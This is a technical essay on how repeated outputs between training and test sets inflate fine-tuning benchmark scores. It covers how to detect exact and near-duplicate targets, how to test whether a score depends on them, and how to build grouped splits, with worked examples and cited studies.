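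A model can score low on a query split for reasons other than an inability to compose new queries. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested models without fine-tuning them, and used query splits because repeated queries might inflate the scores. GPT-3.5 answered 15.4 per cent of the GeoQuery questions correctly with no example in the prompt and 42.3 per cent with one. The example came from the training side of the query split, so the model could not have copied its template. It may instead have learned the dataset's conventions, such as which columns to return.

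Some recent evaluations combine several precautions. *LuthorSQL* (2026), which pairs a slower AI agent with a smaller model that assists it, held out whole databases. It also used 227 newly written questions about eight databases built from public data newer than the agent's training cutoff, tested for memorisation, and ran a test with renamed tables and columns. However, the smaller model's base had already been fine-tuned on all of BIRD's training data, so the databases held out from BIRD were new only to the parts added for *LuthorSQL*.

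### Summaries that share phrases

A summary can share much of its wording with training summaries without matching any one of them in full. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning*, therefore measured the degree of overlap instead of dividing test summaries into repeated and new. For each test summary, they calculated the share of its 4-grams (runs of four words) that appeared anywhere in the training summaries.

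The boat sentence has four 4-grams. If the training set contained "The boat left the harbour at noon", two of them would be on the list, giving an overlap of 50 per cent. The matching 4-grams can come from several training summaries, so a high overlap does not mean that any one of them is similar.

In XSum, a dataset of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles, about 6 per cent of the test summaries had an overlap below 5 per cent, and about 7 per cent above 70 per cent. The median was between 25 and 30 per cent. Choubey and colleagues compared four models on these groups. BART and PEGASUS are pretrained models fine-tuned to write summaries. BRIO trains such a model further to favour the better of several candidate summaries, and REINA adds the summary of the most similar training article to the input.

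On XSum, ROUGE-2 was up to five times as high for the test summaries with the most overlap as for those with the least. On a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the ratio was about 1.5. Summaries in that dataset take much of their wording from the article, so a model can match them by copying the input.

The comparison between models also varied by group. BRIO and REINA did no better than PEGASUS on the XSum summaries with the least overlap. REINA's largest gains were on those with very high overlap, as expected for a system that has access to a training summary when it generates its own.

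### Names that were not in the article

Summaries full of stock phrases may be easier to write, so a higher ROUGE score does not prove that a model is recalling training text. Choubey and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in each output's entities, such as people, places and dates. They counted an entity as remembered if it was also in the reference summary but not in the article. On XSum, the share of remembered entities in REINA's outputs more than tripled from the group with the least overlap to the group with the most.

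The article cannot have supplied these entities directly, but they need not come from fine-tuning. A model may know a politician's first name from pretraining, and REINA can copy a name from the training summary in its input. The measure also misses recall that produces errors, because it counts only entities that match the reference and so raise the score.

Choubey and colleagues asked models trained on XSum to summarise an article about the committee investigating the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. BART, BRIO and PEGASUS all wrote about an investigation into Russia instead, and two of them mentioned interference in the 2016 election. XSum's training summaries mention that investigation several times. The same wording would often have been correct for an article from XSum's test set, which covers the same period as the training set.

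To test this more systematically, they edited facts in XSum articles and checked whether the summaries changed. In one article they changed the date of a painting from 1602 to 1802. A model that still called it a 17th-century painting had ignored the article, while a model that gave the new date or left it out had done nothing wrong. They compared models trained on all of XSum with models trained on subsets in which no 4-gram occurred more than a set number of times:

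| Maximum uses of a 4-gram | Training summaries | New fact correct | Fact left out | Fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44,000 | 35.0% | 41.0% | 24.0% |
| 25 | 136,000 | 45.0% | 26.3% | 28.7% |
| No limit | 204,000 | 34.3% | 29.7% | 36.0% |

The models trained on all the data made the most errors. Those trained under the strictest limit made the fewest, largely because they left out more facts. A limit of 25 gave the most correct updates. Each row covers 300 summaries from three training runs but only 50 different entities, so small differences between rows mean little.

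The subsets also differ in size, but in a separate experiment Choubey and colleagues compared training sets of equal size with many, few or randomly chosen repetitions. The models trained with few repetitions did best on the test summaries with the least overlap but worst on average, with a ROUGE-2 of 18.3 on XSum, compared with 19.2 for random selection and 19.4 for many repetitions. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore choose the training data that made the model worse on unfamiliar stories.

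Three of the researchers judged summaries of 100 newer CNN articles. They rated the summary from the XSum model with a limit of 25 as more relevant for 34 per cent of the articles, and the one from the model trained on everything as more relevant for 24 per cent. The difference in factual consistency was small (17 and 13 per cent). All the models in the study date from 2022 or earlier, and larger models may depend less on the phrases in a single dataset.

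### When outputs ought to recur

Like stock replies and routine commit messages, many of these repeats reflect how people would really use the system, most clearly in the case of database queries. *Reliable Answers for Recurring Questions* (Jivani, Maheshwari and Sarawagi, 2025) analysed questions that managers at a large bank had sent to its database staff. With only the values masked, more than half of the queries would have matched an earlier template if they had arrived one after another. *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?* (Li, Mimno and Jo, 2026) masked tables and columns as well and found that 605 of 4,587 templates, or 13 per cent, covered 70 per cent of 20,489 queries. But those queries came from benchmarks or from a language model, so the bank's records are better evidence of what people ask.

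Reusing known queries can also be more reliable than writing new ones. Jivani and colleagues built a system that looks for a matching template among earlier queries and has the language model fill in only the values, much like the template baseline of 2018. On questions about the BIRD databases that had a matching template, the system was right almost 90 per cent of the time. When the model instead wrote its own queries, with similar ones as examples, it was right about 60 per cent of the time. Many of the template matches were artificial, because the researchers had a language model write the earlier queries.

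So repeated outputs belong in a test of such a system, and the fault lies in using them to support a claim about new outputs. Each claim needs its own test items:

| Claim about the model | Test items that can support it |
|---|---|
| It recognises a known question in new words | Reworded training questions |
| It chooses the right known output for a new question | New questions with a repeated answer or template |
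| It knows facts that were not in the fine-tuning data | New answers |
| It can compose a new query for a familiar database | New templates, known databases |
| It can work with an unfamiliar database | New databases, with repeated and new templates scored separately |
| It can summarise an unfamiliar story | Summaries with little overlap, and a check of facts against the article |

Even a system that only chooses among known outputs needs some test items with new outputs, because it has to detect when no known output fits. If Jivani and colleagues' system picks the wrong template, the query is always wrong. Training a separate model to accept or reject templates raised the accuracy of this step from 73 to 91 per cent. A test made up only of repeated templates could not have measured how often that model correctly rejected a template.

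## How to find repeated outputs and test whether a score depends on them

To score known and new outputs separately, a researcher first has to find which test targets also occur in the training set. A few lines of code can find exact copies and a slower search can find near-duplicates, but paraphrases usually need a human reader. These matches show where memorisation could have raised the score, but further tests are needed to show whether it did.

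### Exact repeats

The program below normalises each target and converts it to a hash, a short code that is always the same for the same text. It then counts how many codes recur.

```
normalise(text): lower-case; punctuation to spaces; merge spaces

for each set in (training, validation, test):
    keys[set] = [hash(normalise(row.target)) for each row]

for (A, B) in ((training, test), (training, validation),
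               (validation, test)):
    known = distinct codes in keys[A]
    repeat rate = (rows of B with a code in known) / (rows of B)
```

Overlap between the validation and test sets matters because choosing a checkpoint by validation score can favour one that happens to do well on the shared targets.

Normalisation should suit the task. Removing punctuation is harmless in most prose, but in code it makes "a + b" and "a - b" identical. The choice of normalisation may also have little effect on the number of repeats found. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) compared ten ways of matching purchase descriptions, and the repeat rate stayed between 54.7 and 61.9 per cent on one dataset and between 60.6 and 61.6 per cent on the other.

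Exact matching misses texts that share a template but differ in their details. Lee and colleagues found web advertisements for flights that were identical except for the airports, countries and dates. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact matching identified 5.81 per cent of 13,197 chatbot prompts as duplicates, while a near-duplicate search identified 31.32 per cent.

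### Near-duplicates

A common measure for this search is Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams that two texts share divided by the number of different n-grams in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"The boat left the harbour before dawn" and "The boat left the port before dawn" each have six word pairs. They share four, and there are eight different pairs in total, so J is 0.5. The search compares each remaining test target with every training target:

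```
for each test target t without an exact match:
    for each distinct training target u:
        s = J(ngrams(t), ngrams(u))
    record the highest s and the target u that produced it
```

Elangovan and colleagues used the same procedure with their word-count measure and averaged the best matches over the test set. A few exact copies and many vague resemblances can produce the same average, so it is better to report the share of test targets whose best match scores above a stated threshold.

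Researchers who clean web pages often use a threshold of 0.8, which is too strict for short targets. If one word changes in the middle of a text of W words, and no n-gram occurs twice, the similarity falls to

J = (W − 2n + 1) / (W + 1)

With runs of three words, the two boat sentences score only 0.25, and a text needs at least 29 words to still score 0.8 after a single change. Short targets therefore need shorter n-grams or a lower threshold, and either means more checking by hand. Searching for long shared passages also misses short duplicates. Lee and colleagues looked for shared runs of 50 tokens, but 90 per cent of the texts in one of their datasets were shorter than that and couldn't match even if they were identical.

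Jaccard similarity is also low when a short target appears inside a longer one. If a 70-word training paragraph contains the whole boat sentence, the two share five of 68 three-word runs, so J is 0.07. But 100 per cent of the test target's n-grams occur in the training target, so that percentage is worth recording alongside J.

### MinHash

Comparing 1,000 test targets with 8,000 training targets takes 8 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can manage. For millions of targets, researchers use MinHash, which replaces each text with a short list of numbers called a signature. Each hash function assigns a number to every n-gram, and the signature records the lowest number in the text. The table uses four functions and, for simplicity, numbers from 1 to 8:

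| Word pair | Occurs in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boat | both | 5 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| boat left | both | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| left the | both | 7 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| before dawn | both | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| the harbour | "harbour" sentence | 6 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| harbour before | "harbour" sentence | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| the port | "port" sentence | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| port before | "port" sentence | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
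| Signature of "harbour" sentence | | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signature of "port" sentence | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The signatures agree in two of four places, so the estimate is 0.5. This works because each of the eight pairs is equally likely to have the lowest number under a given function. The signatures agree in that function's place when the lowest pair is one of the four shared ones, so the chance of agreement equals J. Four functions give a very rough estimate. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error as √(J(1 − J)/k) for k functions, or about 0.06 for 64 functions when J is 0.5.

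To avoid comparing every pair of signatures, the program cuts each one into b bands of r numbers and compares only texts that agree on a whole band. Two texts with similarity s pass this filter with probability

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

The settings make a considerable difference. The table applies the formula to those of *SomaliWeb v1*, *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which covers multilingual pretraining data, and Lee and colleagues:

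| Settings | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SomaliWeb v1*: 16 bands of 4 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| *Mix, MinHash, and Match*: 14 bands of 8 | 5% | 56% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Lee and colleagues: 450 bands of 20 | under 0.1% | 30% | 99% | over 99.9% |

All three then check the surviving pairs with another measure, which removes false matches but can't recover pairs that the filter missed. Missing 8 per cent of the pairs at 0.8 hardly matters when cleaning a web collection, but in an audit it can make the measured repeat rate too low.

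### Reading a sample

N-gram methods fail on paraphrases and, according to Zhang and colleagues, on translations and summaries. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) shows how much they can miss. Its dataset includes altered versions of original posts and records which post each came from. After a random split, MinHash flagged 29.06 per cent of the test texts. Of the 18,606 texts it did not flag, 5,588 (30.0 per cent) shared an origin with a training text. These texts are inputs to a classifier, but a search through paraphrased targets would have the same weakness. Where a record of origins exists, it is more reliable than any comparison of wording.

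Without an automatic test for paraphrase, someone has to look for paraphrases by reading. One can draw 100 test targets that the program labelled new and show the reader each one beside the few training targets with the closest embeddings. If the reader finds no paraphrases, their true share among the targets labelled new is probably below about 3 per cent, the upper end of a 95 per cent interval. This assumes that any paraphrase would be among the training targets shown. Elangovan and colleagues point out that it is circular to use a machine-learning model to judge similarity of meaning in a check on machine-learning models. Reading is still worthwhile because rewritten test items raised scores in the planting experiments.

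### Five tests of dependence

The cheapest test is to score repeated and new targets separately. Rows with the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so four recordings of one sentence provide less evidence than recordings of four sentences. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. With each distinct target as a cluster, n rows, row scores s and mean score s̄, the standard error is approximately

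SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over targets of (Σ over its rows of (s − s̄))² )

Miller applied clustering to a reading test with several questions per passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *evalci* (2026) provides a Python library for these calculations. The formula doesn't apply to corpus BLEU, which isn't an average of row scores. A researcher can instead draw random samples of targets, keeping all rows for each target together, and recompute BLEU for each sample.

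Some researchers divide the test set into several bands by similarity to the training data, instead of two groups, but scores from small bands can be misleading. When Elangovan and colleagues did this for a model that finds gene names, its F1 score rose from 74.5 in the least similar band to 87.1 in the third, then fell to 78.5 in the most similar band, which held only 47 of 5,000 sentences.

The other tests need more work. In the scrambling test, which Yin and colleagues used on brain recordings, each test row gets the input of a row with a different target. A fresh test set should come from the same procedure as the original, and a model that never trained on the dataset should be scored on both sets to show whether the fresh one is harder.

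The most direct test is to retrain the model on a grouped split with the same number of training rows, so that a lower score can't come from having less data. Ideally, the test items stay the same too. Cross-validation achieves this for a whole dataset because it tests on every row once. Elangovan and colleagues divided a set of sentences about proteins into ten parts, either at random or by source document. The F1 scores of three models were 13 to 14 points lower when the sentences were divided by document.

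| Test | Result that suggests dependence | Opposite result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | Repeated targets score much higher. The overall score doesn't describe new targets, but the repeated ones may simply be easier. | The scores are similar. The overall score describes new targets fairly well, though harder repeated targets could hide some recall. |
| Copy baseline | It comes close to the model. The test can't show that the task needs a generative model, but the model may not be copying. | It does much worse. The model does more than find the nearest input, but may still recall targets. |
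| Scrambled inputs | The score holds. The model doesn't need the right input, whether because of recall, teacher forcing or stock wording. | The score collapses. The model uses the input, perhaps only to select a stored target. |
| Fresh test set | The score falls further than the comparison model's. The original result doesn't carry over to new material. | The score holds. The result carries over, if an audit finds no repeats in the fresh set. |
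| Retraining | The score falls on the same test items. Training on their targets had raised it. | The score holds. This model gained little from the repeats at this size and number of epochs. |

### From raw counts to a verdict

Suppose a museum fine-tunes a model to write short catalogue entries from photographs of coins. It splits 10,000 photographs at random, 8,000 of them for training and 1,000 for testing, and reports that 51 per cent of the test entries match the curators' wording exactly. It wants to use the model on types of coin that it has never catalogued. An audit produces these counts:

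| Step | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | 580 of 1,000 test entries | 58% |
| Near-duplicates | 40 more, with typing errors | 62% in total |
| Hand reading | 3 paraphrases in a sample of 100 from the other 380 | about 11 more entries |
| Correct on repeated entries | 434 of 620 | 70% |
| Correct on new entries | 76 of 380 | 20% |
| Copy baseline | 372 of 1,000, all repeated | 37% |
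| Scrambled photographs | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Fresh photographs, all new types | 38 of 200 | 19% |

The 620 repeated rows contain only 155 distinct entries, with four photographs each. The model gets all four right for 100 entries, two for 17 and none for 38. The mean is 0.7, so the deviations add up to 1.2, −0.8 and −2.8 per entry respectively. The sum of their squares is

100 × 1.44 + 17 × 0.64 + 38 × 7.84 = 452.8

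and the standard error is √452.8 / 620, or 3.4 points. Treating the rows as independent would have given 1.8. The 380 new entries are all different, and their standard error is 2.1 points. The gap of 50 points therefore has a 95 per cent interval of about 42 to 58.

Some of that gap could come from difficulty, so the museum picks 31 of the 155 repeated entries at random and trains a model without their 992 training photographs. It trains a comparison model without 992 photographs chosen at random from the rest. On the 124 test photographs of the 31 entries, the comparison model gets 87 right (70 per cent) and the model that never saw the entries gets 32 right (26 per cent). The second model loses all four photographs for 13 entries, three for one entry and none for the other 17. The effect is 44 percentage points, with an interval of 27 to 62 after clustering by entry.

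Repeated entries make up 62 per cent of the test set, so training on them added about 0.62 × 44 = 27 points to the overall score, or between 17 and 38 allowing for the interval. The rest of the gap is small and arises because the repeated entries were slightly easier. The model uses the photographs, since scrambling them sharply lowers its score, but it seems to use them largely to retrieve memorised entries. The museum can report a score of 51 per cent for a mixture of coins like that in its archive, but should expect about 20 per cent for uncatalogued types.

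### Two measures that disagree

The separate scores and the retraining roughly agree in the museum example, but not in Gupta's study, published in September 2026. The model in that study classifies text rather than generating it. It reads a purchase description such as "MISC PLUMBING SUPPLIES BLDG 4" and assigns a commodity code. The codes should recur, so the relevant overlap is in the descriptions, which repeat because organisations buy the same things again.

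The data are 1.26 million purchases by state agencies in California and Washington. In a random split, 60.7 and 61.2 per cent of test lines had text that also appeared in the training set. Gupta compared this with a grouped split, which keeps all lines with the same text in the same set. Across three simple models, both datasets and four levels of detail in the codes, grouping lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points. The table gives results for the most detailed codes and includes DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer that Gupta fine-tuned once per split. The seen and new columns come from the random split, and some differences reflect rounding.

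| State and model | Seen text | New text | Gap | Random split | Grouped split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, naive Bayes | 56.0 | 31.9 | 24.1 | 45.9 | 40.8 | 5.1 |
| California, nearest neighbour | 53.0 | 29.2 | 23.8 | 43.0 | 34.5 | 8.6 |
| California, DistilBERT | 54.0 | 29.6 | 24.4 | 43.8 | 40.4 | 3.4 |
| Washington, naive Bayes | 84.9 | 69.4 | 15.5 | 78.9 | 76.4 | 2.5 |
| Washington, nearest neighbour | 95.9 | 73.9 | 22.0 | 87.5 | 79.5 | 8.0 |
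| Washington, DistilBERT | 92.5 | 78.5 | 14.0 | 87.1 | 83.0 | 4.1 |

Accuracy on seen text is low in California partly because buyers often gave the same text different codes. A model given only the text could therefore reach at most 79.4 per cent there.

On the California data, DistilBERT's accuracy fell from 43.8 per cent with the random split to 40.4 per cent with the grouped split. It would have fallen to 29.6 per cent if every test line had become as hard as the lines with new text in the random split. One likely reason for the smaller drop is that the two splits contain different kinds of new text. In a random split, a description with many lines almost always has one in the training set, so the lines with new text are mostly rare purchases. Grouping moves some common descriptions entirely into the test set, and a model can often classify those from similar products. Gupta also notes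 that near-duplicates and brand names remain on both sides of the grouped split, and that its training set is more varied. The accuracy gap between seen and new text therefore overstates how much repetition added to the score, while the drop in accuracy between splits can understate it.

Subtracting a fixed amount from published scores would not correct them, because the effect of grouping varies by model and dataset. On the California data, switching from a random to a grouped split lowered the score of nearest-neighbour search by 8.6 points and that of DistilBERT by 3.4. The drop for naive Bayes was twice as large in California as in Washington. A fixed correction would also leave some models looking tied when they are not. On the Washington data, nearest-neighbour search and DistilBERT were 0.3 points apart with the random split, but DistilBERT was about 3.5 points ahead with the grouped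 split.

Gupta also had something close to a fresh test, because a commercial product he develops uses a model only for lines that match no earlier purchase. Reviewers at three organisations accepted 351 of the model's 1,084 suggestions, or 32.4 per cent. That is close to the 31.9 per cent that naive Bayes scored on new text in California, and well below its overall score of 45.9 per cent. The two figures may be close partly by luck, because the organisations used different codes and their individual rates spanned about nine points.

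### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a score on a fine-tuning dataset if the paper gives:

- the unit that the researchers assigned to each set, such as a row, sentence, person or project
- the number of rows and of distinct targets in each set
- the repeat rate, with the normalisation, and the near-duplicate rate, with the measure and threshold
- scores on repeated and new targets, with intervals over distinct targets
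- the score of a copy baseline, and whether the evaluation used teacher forcing
- the split itself, with identifiers for whatever the rows share

Dataset creators can easily omit identifiers, which are hard to reconstruct later. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audited 128 datasets for classifying time series, such as heart recordings. In 17 of them, some test series were identical to training series, and 65 gave too little information about subjects or sessions to check whether the training and test sets shared a source.

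The most developed argument for disclosure concerns large pretrained models. Zhang and colleagues want developers who report results on public tests to release either their training data or statistics on how much it overlaps with the test data. They compare these statistics to the confidence intervals that statisticians publish with their estimates. Of 30 models they examined in 2024, nine met this standard, four through open training data and five through a published overlap analysis. They also proposed a shared protocol for measuring overlap. A few developers showed interest, but the protocol didn't spread, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

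Later audits give little sign of progress. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, judged that none of 13 companies adequately disclosed overlap. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the index's criterion to the pretraining of 41 models or groups of models, and none met it. This criterion is stricter than the one Zhang and colleagues used, so the results don't show a fall from nine to zero. Zhang and colleagues gave credit to OLMo and Llama 3.1, but Islam and Zaman did not, because they didn't count overlap figures for selected tests as full disclosure.

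Researchers who split a single fine-tuning dataset can report the repeat rate next to the score. They should also name the base model, since its pretraining data may contain the same targets.

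## How to split data so that no output crosses, and what it costs

Once an audit has found repeated targets, a researcher can split the dataset again, assigning whole groups of rows to the training or test set instead of single rows. This usually takes only a short program and no new data. Deciding which rows belong together is harder, because a rule that joins too many can leave almost nothing to test on.

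### Grouping ten rows

The program starts with one group for each distinct target, using the same normalisation as the audit. It then merges the groups of near-duplicate targets, assigns each group to a set and checks the result:

```
group the rows by normalised target
for each pair of near-duplicate targets (u, v):
    merge the group of u with the group of v
shuffle the groups
for each group:
    put all its rows in the set with the most places left
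for each pair of sets:
    report an error if they share a target or a near-duplicate pair
```

Suppose the museum has only ten photographs and wants six for training, two for validation and two for testing. It counts two entries as near-duplicates if they have the same number of words and differ in only one:

| Photograph | Target | Group by exact text | Group with near-duplicates | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
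| 1 | Silver penny of Edward I, London. | a | A | Training |
| 2 | silver penny of Edward I, London | a | A | Training |
| 3 | Silver penny of Edward II, London | b | A | Training |
| 4 | Silver penny of Edward II, Durham | c | A | Training |
| 5 | Bronze medal of a sailing ship | d | B | Training |
| 6 | Bronze medal of a sailing ship | d | B | Training |
| 7 | Gold noble of Richard II | e | C | Validation |
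| 8 | Copper token of a Bristol grocer | f | D | Test |
| 9 | Copper token of a Bristol baker | g | D | Test |
| 10 | Lead seal of a wool merchant | h | E | Validation |

Here the shuffle produced the order B, A, D, C, E. Training has the most places left at first, so B and A fill it. The test and validation sets then have two places each, and a random choice between them puts D in the test set. C and E go to validation.

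Entries 1 and 4 differ in two words, so they are not near-duplicates of each other. They are in the same group because entry 3 is a near-duplicate of both.

A curator might object that Edward I and Edward II are different kings, and that telling them apart is the whole task. The museum could then keep those entries in separate groups, but a model could get five of the six words right from memory. Exact match would still fairly test whether the model recognised the king, but the memorised words would inflate its BLEU score.

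On a large dataset, the program can skip any two targets that are already in the same group, since comparing them cannot change the groups. *Critical Mass* (Oga, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used this shortcut to group 227,690 molecules, and it removed 97.8 per cent of the comparisons that remained after faster checks.

When a dataset grows, reshuffling it can move old rows between sets without warning, even with the same random seed. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning rows by a stable hash of whatever the rows in a group share. For example, a group might go to the test set whenever its hash falls in the lowest tenth of the possible values. This method makes the set sizes approximate. A new row can also still be a near-duplicate of targets in two different sets, and the simplest solution is to leave that row out.

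Some datasets already record which rows belong together. Chakravorty's style-rewriting dataset has three rows for each of 487 paragraphs. Chakravorty split it by paragraph, assigning 414 paragraphs (1,242 pairs) to training and 73 (219 pairs) to evaluation. With a random split of the rows in about the same proportions, 98 per cent of the test pairs would have had a target that also appeared in training. Grouping by source paragraph does not catch a passage that the scientist reused in two papers, so a search for near-duplicates is still worthwhile.

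### How chains of links can join a whole dataset

The groups in the coin example are connected components. If we draw a line between every two targets that are near-duplicates, a connected component is a group in which the lines connect every target to every other, directly or through other targets, and no line leads out of the group. If each component stays within one split, no near-duplicate pair can cross between splits.

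A few lines can link rows into very large groups, especially if rows belong together for more than one reason. Suppose a researcher wants to keep each document in one set and also keep similar sentences together. If every document ends with the same sentence, all the documents end up in one group.

Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured this in six collections of instructions and similar texts. They grouped passages by similar text, by document, and by both. The table gives the share of passages in the largest component for three of the collections:

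| Collection | Similar text | Same document | Both | Effective number of groups with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3% | 1.6% | 98.8% | 1.02 |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 41.6% | 5.8 |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 267 |

If pⱼ is the share of passages in group j, the effective number of groups is

1 / Σⱼ pⱼ²

which equals the ordinary number of groups when they are all the same size. Doc2Dial has 18 components under the combined rule, but one of them is so large that the effective number is barely above one. WIQA has only 63 links between similar passages, so combining the rules does little harm. In the other three collections, the largest component held 10 to 14 per cent of the passages. The collections are not a representative sample, so a researcher has to measure the components of each new dataset.

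A grouping rule that works on a small dataset can also fail as the dataset grows, because each new item may join two existing groups. Researchers who identify molecules from laboratory measurements chose their rule using about 29,000 molecules. When Oga and colleagues applied the same rule to 227,690 molecules, 95.5 per cent fell into one group, leaving at most 4.5 per cent for testing.

One remedy is to build each group around a central item and admit only items that closely resemble it, as Lobandi and colleagues did with photographs of hardware. In the coin example, if entry 1 were the centre, entries 2 and 3 would join it and entry 4 would form its own group. This prevents long chains, but entries 3 and 4 are near-duplicates and could now end up in different sets.

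In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) instead divide a large component into densely linked parts and assign each part to a split. They then delete every training row that still has a link to a test row. If entry 4 went to the test set, they would delete entry 3 from training. This removes the overlap but loses some training data. The loss is small if the parts have few links between them.

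*Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* proves that finding the best such compromise is NP-hard, so no known method can find it quickly for every large dataset. The DataSAIL software uses an approximation. For most text datasets, a researcher can start with exact targets, add near-duplicates at a strict threshold, and check the size of the largest component before adding anything else.

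### An agent that seemed to learn

Splitting the Oracle-to-PostgreSQL dataset required this kind of compromise. Grynets and colleagues built an agent in which a large language model rewrites Oracle code for PostgreSQL. The agent stores its own outputs for the training examples in a memory and retrieves some of them when it works on a new example. The study tests retrieved memory rather than fine-tuning, because the model's weights never change, but a repeated target can inflate the score in both cases.

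Each reference is a PostgreSQL documentation example on a related topic, not a translation, and nobody reviewed the pairs. The score, called reference conformity, runs from 0 to 1 and combines exact match with the similarity of tokens and SQL constructs. It measures agreement with a related example, so a correct translation could score badly.

Grynets and colleagues had planned to keep each family of documentation pages in one set, but their script did not apply the setting and split the 1,833 pairs at random. This is how 264 of the 367 test examples (72 per cent) came to have a repeated target. The table gives the average scores on this split and on a later one grouped by target:

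| System | Random split, all 367 | 264 repeated targets | 103 new targets | Grouped split, all 374 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without memory | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| With memory of verified outputs | 0.161 | 0.166 | 0.148 | 0.178 |
| With memory of all outputs | 0.163 | 0.167 | 0.152 | not run |
| Copy baseline | 0.222 | 0.267 | 0.109 | 0.119 |

On the random split, the memory of verified outputs raised the score by 0.015 (95 per cent interval 0.004 to 0.025), averaged over families of documentation pages. The gain was 0.023 on repeated targets and 0.002 on new ones (95 per cent interval −0.008 to 0.011). The copy baseline beat every system that used the language model, the best of which scored 0.163. It returned the exact reference for 47 test examples but came last on new targets.

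The memory held the agent's outputs, not the references, so a reference could leak into the test only if an output closely resembled it. By the end of training, the full agent, which also adapted its strategy, had stored only one output that passed its checks. It retrieved that output as a positive example for 356 of the 367 test examples. The three test examples that gained most had the same target as that output.

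Grynets and colleagues then tried grouping the pairs by both target and documentation family, but this put 1,754 of them (96 per cent) in one component. Grouping by target alone gave 664 groups, the largest with 51 pairs, and left the sets almost the same size as before. Most documentation families still crossed the split. The copy baseline no longer returned any exact references, and its score fell from 0.222 to 0.119.

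On the new split, the memory raised the average score from 0.149 to 0.178, a larger gain than before, but 88 per cent of it came from 42 test examples with the same target. When each target counted equally, the gain was 0.005, with an interval of −0.003 to 0.017. Grouping had kept that target out of training, but the scores of the 42 examples still changed together in the test. Scores on a grouped split therefore need averaging by target as well as by row.

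The rerun had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of 0.018, so it could have missed a smaller one. No stored output passed the agent's checks, and the agent retrieved only failed attempts as warnings. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a memory containing good examples would help. The language model without memory beat the copy baseline by 0.022 per target, so it contributed something that copying could not.

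### New people and new texts at once

A brain decoder may have to work for a new person who hears a new text. Yin and colleagues designed a split that keeps both people and texts apart. Suppose four people each hear the same four texts, which gives 16 recordings. The procedure has three steps:

1. Pick one recording of each text, spreading the picks evenly over the people. The asterisks in the grid mark these picks.
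2. Divide the picks by person. Dev goes to the test set and takes Text 4 along, while the other three people and texts go to training.
3. Add every other recording whose person and text are both in training, and do the same for the test set. Discard the rest.

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | train* | train | train | discard |
| Ben | train | train* | train | discard |
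| Chloe | train | train | train* | discard |
| Dev | discard | discard | discard | test* |

Nine recordings remain for training and one for testing. Dev's recording of Text 1 cannot go in the training set because Dev is a test person, and it cannot go in the test set because the model has trained on Text 1. Linking all recordings that share a person or a text would make the grid a single connected component, so it cannot be split without discarding some recordings.

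For fMRI, Yin and colleagues keep whole stories apart in the second step, because neighbouring passages of a story overlap.

The test set shrinks most. If every person hears every text, holding out 10 per cent of the people and 10 per cent of the texts leaves 81 per cent of the recordings for training and only 1 per cent for testing, and discards the other 18 per cent. Yin and colleagues suggest that creators of future datasets recruit new people for the validation and test sets and give them texts that nobody else hears. Those recordings would form separate components, so a researcher could use all of them.

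A developer who needs a decoder only for people already in the dataset can group by text alone and keep all 16 recordings. The four recordings of text 4 would then form the test set, and the twelve recordings of the other texts would form the training set.

### What grouping costs

Grouping by target alone keeps every row, but the model may train on fewer distinct targets. Chakravorty's models trained on 414 of the 487 paragraphs with the grouped split, whereas a random split of the rows would probably have included all but one or two. After the evaluation, a developer can restore the missing targets by training a final model on the whole dataset, but no held-out rows then remain to test that model.

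Having fewer independent test items is often a bigger problem. In the Oracle study, regrouping halved the number of distinct test targets from 236 to 118, although the number of test rows stayed about the same. As a result, the smallest gain the test could reliably detect rose from about 0.013 to 0.018.

*KinyaMed* describes a more extreme case, in which the evaluation set for a classifier of medical messages had 17,942 rows generated from nine sentences. One phrase in its corpus yielded 446 rows that differ only in details such as the greeting and the time expression. The project's automatic check counts distinct sentences, so it returned no verdict on the classifier, and generating more rows would not have helped. A researcher in this position needs new targets or, failing that, can rotate the groups so that each serves as test data once.

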